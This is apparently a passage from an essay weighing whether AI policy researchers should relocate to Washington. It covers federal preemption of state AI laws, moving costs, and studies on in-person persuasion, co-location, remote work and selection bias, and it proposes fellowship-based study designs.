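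A bigger threat to state work is preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that does this for AI in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts how the administration has tried to do it without one:

- In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
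- In March 2026, the White House published a framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. But threats and lawsuits can influence states before a court settles that question. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still pending. Even so, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that other states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president's order.

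Congress may settle the matter in 2027. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Their later FRONTIER Act covers the most advanced models. As summarised in July in Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, which are risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still make rules for companies and people who use AI, protect children, and decide what their own agencies buy.

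In November, Trahan made a proposal much friendlier to the states. Federal law would set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which helps Trahan's proposal, though President Trump could veto it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

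If federal law set only a minimum standard, someone in Albany or Sacramento could keep working on stricter rules for AI developers. Under the July version, much of that work would stop, and they might have to switch to an issue such as state purchasing or children's safety. Either way, they would have good reason to follow the negotiations in Washington, but they could do that from home.

### What moving costs

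Employers differ in how much they pay toward relocation. IAPS offers its special projects staff up to $6,000, twice what Horizon offers its fellows, while CSET offers nothing.

Living in Washington also costs more after the move. Prices there have been roughly a tenth above the national average in recent years, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal statistics agency, and housing accounts for much of the difference. IAPS pays 10% more in Washington, so a researcher with base pay of $80,000 would get an extra $8,000 a year, or about $670 a month, before tax. If she came from a place with average prices, the higher cost of living would use up most or all of that. She would probably lose money moving from a cheap town in Ohio and save some moving from San Francisco, where IAPS pays the same 10% supplement.

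These figures leave out family circumstances that often decide whether someone moves, such as a partner who would have to find a new job or a parent who needs looking after. Travel is easier to arrange than a move. IAPS pays for its special projects staff's required trips to Washington and helps with the cost of care for dependants while staff are away. Four weeks a year is still a lot of time away from a small child, but the family doesn't have to move.

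## Evidence on whether being there makes a difference

No study seems to compare AI policy workers in Washington with similar people elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from studies of state lobbyists, students asking for favours, university researchers and software engineers. It bears on whether people persuade better face to face, whether working near others builds contacts and skills, and whether a Washington address makes officials easier to reach. The evidence is fairly good on skills but thin on access.

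### Does meeting in person persuade people?

In *Social Lobbying* (2022), the political scientist Christian Grose and colleagues report an experiment in which a lobbying firm randomly divided California's state legislators into three groups. The firm asked one group for meetings in their offices and another for meetings in a local restaurant, and left the third alone. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy and to post that support on social media.

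Legislators in the restaurant group supported the policy over 25 percentage points more often than those in either of the other groups, according to the researchers' own account in Good Authority, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports an effect of 12 points for the same experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

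This result fits Moss's advice never to waste a meal. But the lobbyist met people in person at both the restaurant and the office, so the experiment can't show whether a restaurant meeting works better than a video call. The office meetings also did no better than no contact at all, which counts against the view that meeting in person is enough by itself. Nor does the result show that a lobbyist needs to live nearby, since one could have flown up from Los Angeles for the dinners.

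Camp and colleagues ran four experiments in two other state legislatures and found no effect from lobbyists. In the first, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature briefed members in their offices on bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but they were no more likely to cosponsor the bills. A legislative staffer gave the same information to other members, and their support rose by about 4 points after an adjustment for which bills they heard about. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges sent information to about 200 legislators, mostly by email, and this had no effect either.

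All three lobbyists already had strong relationships in their legislatures, so being well known there was evidently not enough. Working for the legislature did help, which favours living in Washington, but only for people who take government jobs there. The experiments measured only public support for existing proposals, so they provide little evidence about Moss's kind of influence, which came from changing a proposal in private before anyone had to take a position.

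Outside politics, people can be far more likely to agree to a request made in person than one sent by email. In *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), 45 students each asked ten strangers at their university to fill in a questionnaire. Students who asked in person got about seven of the ten to agree, on average. Those who sent emails got 0.2, although they had expected more than five.

Most of that gap probably comes from people ignoring emails from strangers. In a second experiment, strangers who had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for a dollar were asked to proofread something for free. About 5.4 out of 7 agreed in person, compared with 2.4 out of 7 by email. They also trusted the person asking more in person. So if a junior researcher emails 30 congressional staffers and gets no replies, that doesn't show that nobody wants to talk about AI.

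Video is the more important comparison because few people would do AI policy work entirely by cold email. *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email* (Reynolds, 2022) describes a later study by the same two researchers, in which people asked five friends to proofread half a page. Asking in person worked better than video calls, audio calls or recorded messages, and calls worked better than email. Bohns put the advantage of asking in person over calls at 67% in one experiment, according to beSpacific's *Should I email, text, or call*. Video had no clear advantage over audio, according to *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021), a summary of the study, so choosing phone over video probably makes little difference.

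People who agree to a small favour may not follow through, though. LSE's *People are more likely to promise to help you* reports an experiment in which people kept only 36% to 51% of their promises, depending on how they were asked, and the differences between channels weren't statistically significant. Congressional staff are also more used to saying no than students are.

A better reason to meet someone in person at least once is that it seems to help people judge whether the other person will cooperate. In two experiments summarised in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Can we judge cooperativeness over Zoom*, people met a stranger briefly and then guessed whether the stranger would cooperate with them. Those who met face to face guessed much more accurately than those who met by video, who did no better than chance. A staffer deciding whether to rely on a new adviser makes a similar judgement.

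These experiments all compare ways of making contact. None compares people who live near an official with people who travel to see one, so the evidence supports visits about as well as residence. Amir, the chip researcher in Seattle, could fly in for three days four times a year, hold about 40 meetings, and use video in between. He would still miss the unplanned lunches, and nobody has measured how much those matter.

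### Does working near people build contacts and skills?

*The effect of co-location on human communication networks* (Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues, 2022) analysed 18 months of email among 2,834 faculty and postdocs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which halted in-person research on 23 March 2020. It counted weak ties, meaning pairs of people who email each other but have no email contact in common. Such ties carry news between groups that don't otherwise talk, and tips about unadvertised jobs often spread this way.

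When the campus closed, researchers formed 39% fewer new weak ties each weekday, but their total number of weak ties fell by only 6%. People kept most of their contacts but made new ones more slowly. This is bad for someone starting out but fairly harmless, at least for a while, for someone with 15 years of contacts. The overall loss was modest, at about 5,100 weak ties over the next 16 months, or fewer than two per researcher.

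At MIT, new weak ties became clearly rarer between people in different labs whose offices were within 150 metres of each other, but there was no significant change between people who worked further apart. If Washington is similar, a researcher who moves there and works from a flat in Arlington will get few of these chance contacts. She would need to share a building with other policy people or go to a lot of events.

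Weak ties partly recovered after MIT reopened in September 2021, with many labs limiting people to three days a week on campus. The closure is an imperfect test, because the pandemic also stopped conferences, travel and shared meals. But one would expect this pattern if people make new contacts by running into each other.

The best evidence on skills comes from software engineers at a large online retailer. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026) examines the comments engineers got when colleagues reviewed their code. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers on the teams that sat together got 1.92 more comments per program, or 24% more. When the offices closed in 2020 and everyone worked from home, the gap shrank by 1.47 comments.

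The closure makes this evidence much more convincing than a simple comparison of the two kinds of team. Most of the advantage of the teams that sat together vanished when they went home. Even if the firm had put its friendliest engineers on those teams, friendliness can't easily explain the drop, because they would have been just as friendly in April 2020.

After the firm told staff to return to the office three days a week, engineers whose teams sat together became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs than those on scattered teams. The gains for younger and newer engineers were about twice the average. But experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, because helping other people takes time. For a senior researcher with a long paper to finish, that is a good argument for not moving to Washington.

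The ten-minute walk reduced feedback as much as being several states away. When a team that sat together hired one person elsewhere, feedback fell even among those who still shared an office, apparently because their meetings moved online. So a junior analyst choosing a policy job should ask where her supervisor and teammates work, as well as where the office is. If she moved to Washington but her manager was in London, she would pay Washington rent and miss much of the training.

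The same mechanism seems likely to apply to policy work. The engineers who sat near their teammates asked more follow-up questions, and a beginner who sits next to the person correcting her memo can ask what was wrong with it. Policy work does differ from programming. A think tank director can mark up a memo by email, and briefings have no equivalent of a bug count.

Remote jobs may also be harder for juniors to get. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026) reports that the retailer kept hiring more experienced people for its scattered teams even after its offices reopened. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Emanuel and her co-authors estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24. In May 2026, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler also proposed a similar explanation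 for weak junior hiring, according to The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026).

This evidence doesn't show that people need to be in the office every day. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) describes a six-month experiment with 1,612 graduate employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came in all week. Since nobody chooses their birthday, the two groups should have been equally ambitious at the start.

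Working from home two days a week cut the share of employees who quit from 7.2% to 4.8%. It had no detectable effect on performance reviews or promotions over the next two years, or on how much code engineers wrote. Managers had expected it to reduce productivity by 2.6% on average, but afterwards they thought it had raised productivity by 1%.

This is reassuring about hybrid jobs such as those at CSET, but it isn't evidence for fully remote work, since everyone came in at least three days a week. The employees had also been at the company for 6.4 years on average, so most were past the stage at which Ruth was learning to write a one-page memo. On Wednesdays and Fridays, the people who had to come in found many of their colleagues missing. If that hurt both groups equally, the comparison would not reveal it.

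Even fewer days may be enough to help. Under the three-day rule, the retailer's engineers came in only 1.9 days a week on average, mostly between Tuesday and Thursday, and code quality still improved on the teams that sat together. Two days with her whole team would probably help a junior analyst more than four days in a half-empty office.

Juniors can also learn in a fully remote organisation if they have long-serving colleagues. At a Japanese company with no office work, newer employees produced more when their teammates had been there longer, according to *Experienced teammates increase productivity in remote work*. Having highly productive teammates or exchanging more messages didn't have a comparable effect. The company had no office staff for comparison, so the newer employees might have learned even faster in person. Someone offered a first job at a remote-first think tank would benefit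 from asking how long the rest of the team has worked there.

### Does a Washington address bring more access?

For ordinary meetings with Congress, it helps most to live in the member's district. The Congressional Management Foundation drew on nearly 450 responses from congressional staff for a guide to such meetings, and one House scheduler wrote that constituents "take top priority over any other type of request" (Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do's and Don'ts* (2014)). In the foundation's 2015 survey, 94% of staff said that in-person visits from constituents would have at least some influence on an undecided lawmaker (*Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017)). Staff have a reason to say that voters matter, so that figure is probably too high. Still, someone who moves from Iowa to the District of Columbia goes from having two senators to having none.

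Experts usually get meetings because of what they know, and they can now hold many of those meetings remotely. Virtual meetings with congressional staff have remained popular since the pandemic, according to Roll Call's *Constituent engagement over the decades* (2025), though they are usually shorter than meetings in person. A shorter meeting may be enough to answer a question about chip smuggling, but it leaves less time for the gossip at the end, when a visitor might learn which senator objects to the bill.

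Washington think tanks may well get more press coverage and more invitations to testify than think tanks elsewhere, but a count by city wouldn't show that location was the reason. They may also be older and richer, and employ more people to call journalists and committee staff. RAND, which is based in Santa Monica, probably owes its access more to its size and reputation than to its location. Causation could just as easily run the other way, because organisations that want to testify have a reason to open offices in Washington.

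A fair comparison of think tanks inside and outside Washington would match them by age, budget and number of staff. Another approach would be to follow a single organisation before and after it opened a Washington office, for example by counting GovAI's briefings for Congress in the two years before its office opened and the two years after. That comparison would have to allow for the extra researchers GovAI hired and for Congress's growing interest in AI.

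### Why success in Washington proves little

Nearly every success story that people cite in favour of moving to Washington has a selection problem. Ambitious people move there because they badly want policy careers, and people that motivated tend to get them.

Suppose 200 people want to work in AI policy. Half are very determined, and 60% of them will get a policy job wherever they live. The other half are less determined, and only 20% will get one, wherever they live. Now suppose that 80 of the determined people move to Washington, along with 20 of the others. Of the 100 people who move, 52 get jobs, compared with 28 of the 100 who don't. Moving appears to nearly double the chance of getting a job, although in this example it has no effect.

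A survey of people working in AI policy can also make moving to Washington look like a cause of getting a job when the job came first. Ruth, for example, moved after she got a job there, but the survey would count her as a successful Washington resident.

Selection could also hide a real benefit of moving. Some people stay in San Francisco because AI companies have offered them excellent jobs. If they go on to influence policy from there, they might have had even more influence in Washington. So the comparison could be wrong in either direction, though it more likely overstates the benefit of moving.

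### A better study

Fellowship applications offer one way to separate the effect of being in Washington from differences in ability and motivation. Suppose a fellowship scores its applicants and takes the top 30. The people ranked 30th and 31st are probably about equally able and keen, but only the first gets the fellowship year in Washington. Researchers could take ten years of applicants, compare those who only just got in with those who only just missed, and check five years later who works in policy and whether officials use their work.

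Researchers would need the fellowship's original scores, and few applicants would fall near the cutoff each year. Some who narrowly missed it would move to Washington anyway or get in the following year, which would make the fellowship look less useful than it was. The bigger difficulty is that the study, like Horizon's alumni figures, couldn't separate the effect of Washington from that of the salary and training.

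Assigning locations at random would solve that. IAPS could ask which fellows would accept either home or Washington for their ten flexible weeks, then randomly choose where each of those fellows works. Everyone would have the same pay, supervisors and two-week visit. Later, judges could rate the fellows' papers without knowing where each had worked, and researchers could ask officials which fellows they still talked to.

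With about 30 fellows every six months, a study would have 180 participants after three years if everyone agreed to take part. That would give it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, such as a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who get policy jobs. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take nearly 13 years. Even then, the study would measure only the effect of about ten extra weeks in Washington at the start of a career, which would be little help to a senior researcher deciding whether to leave Seattle.
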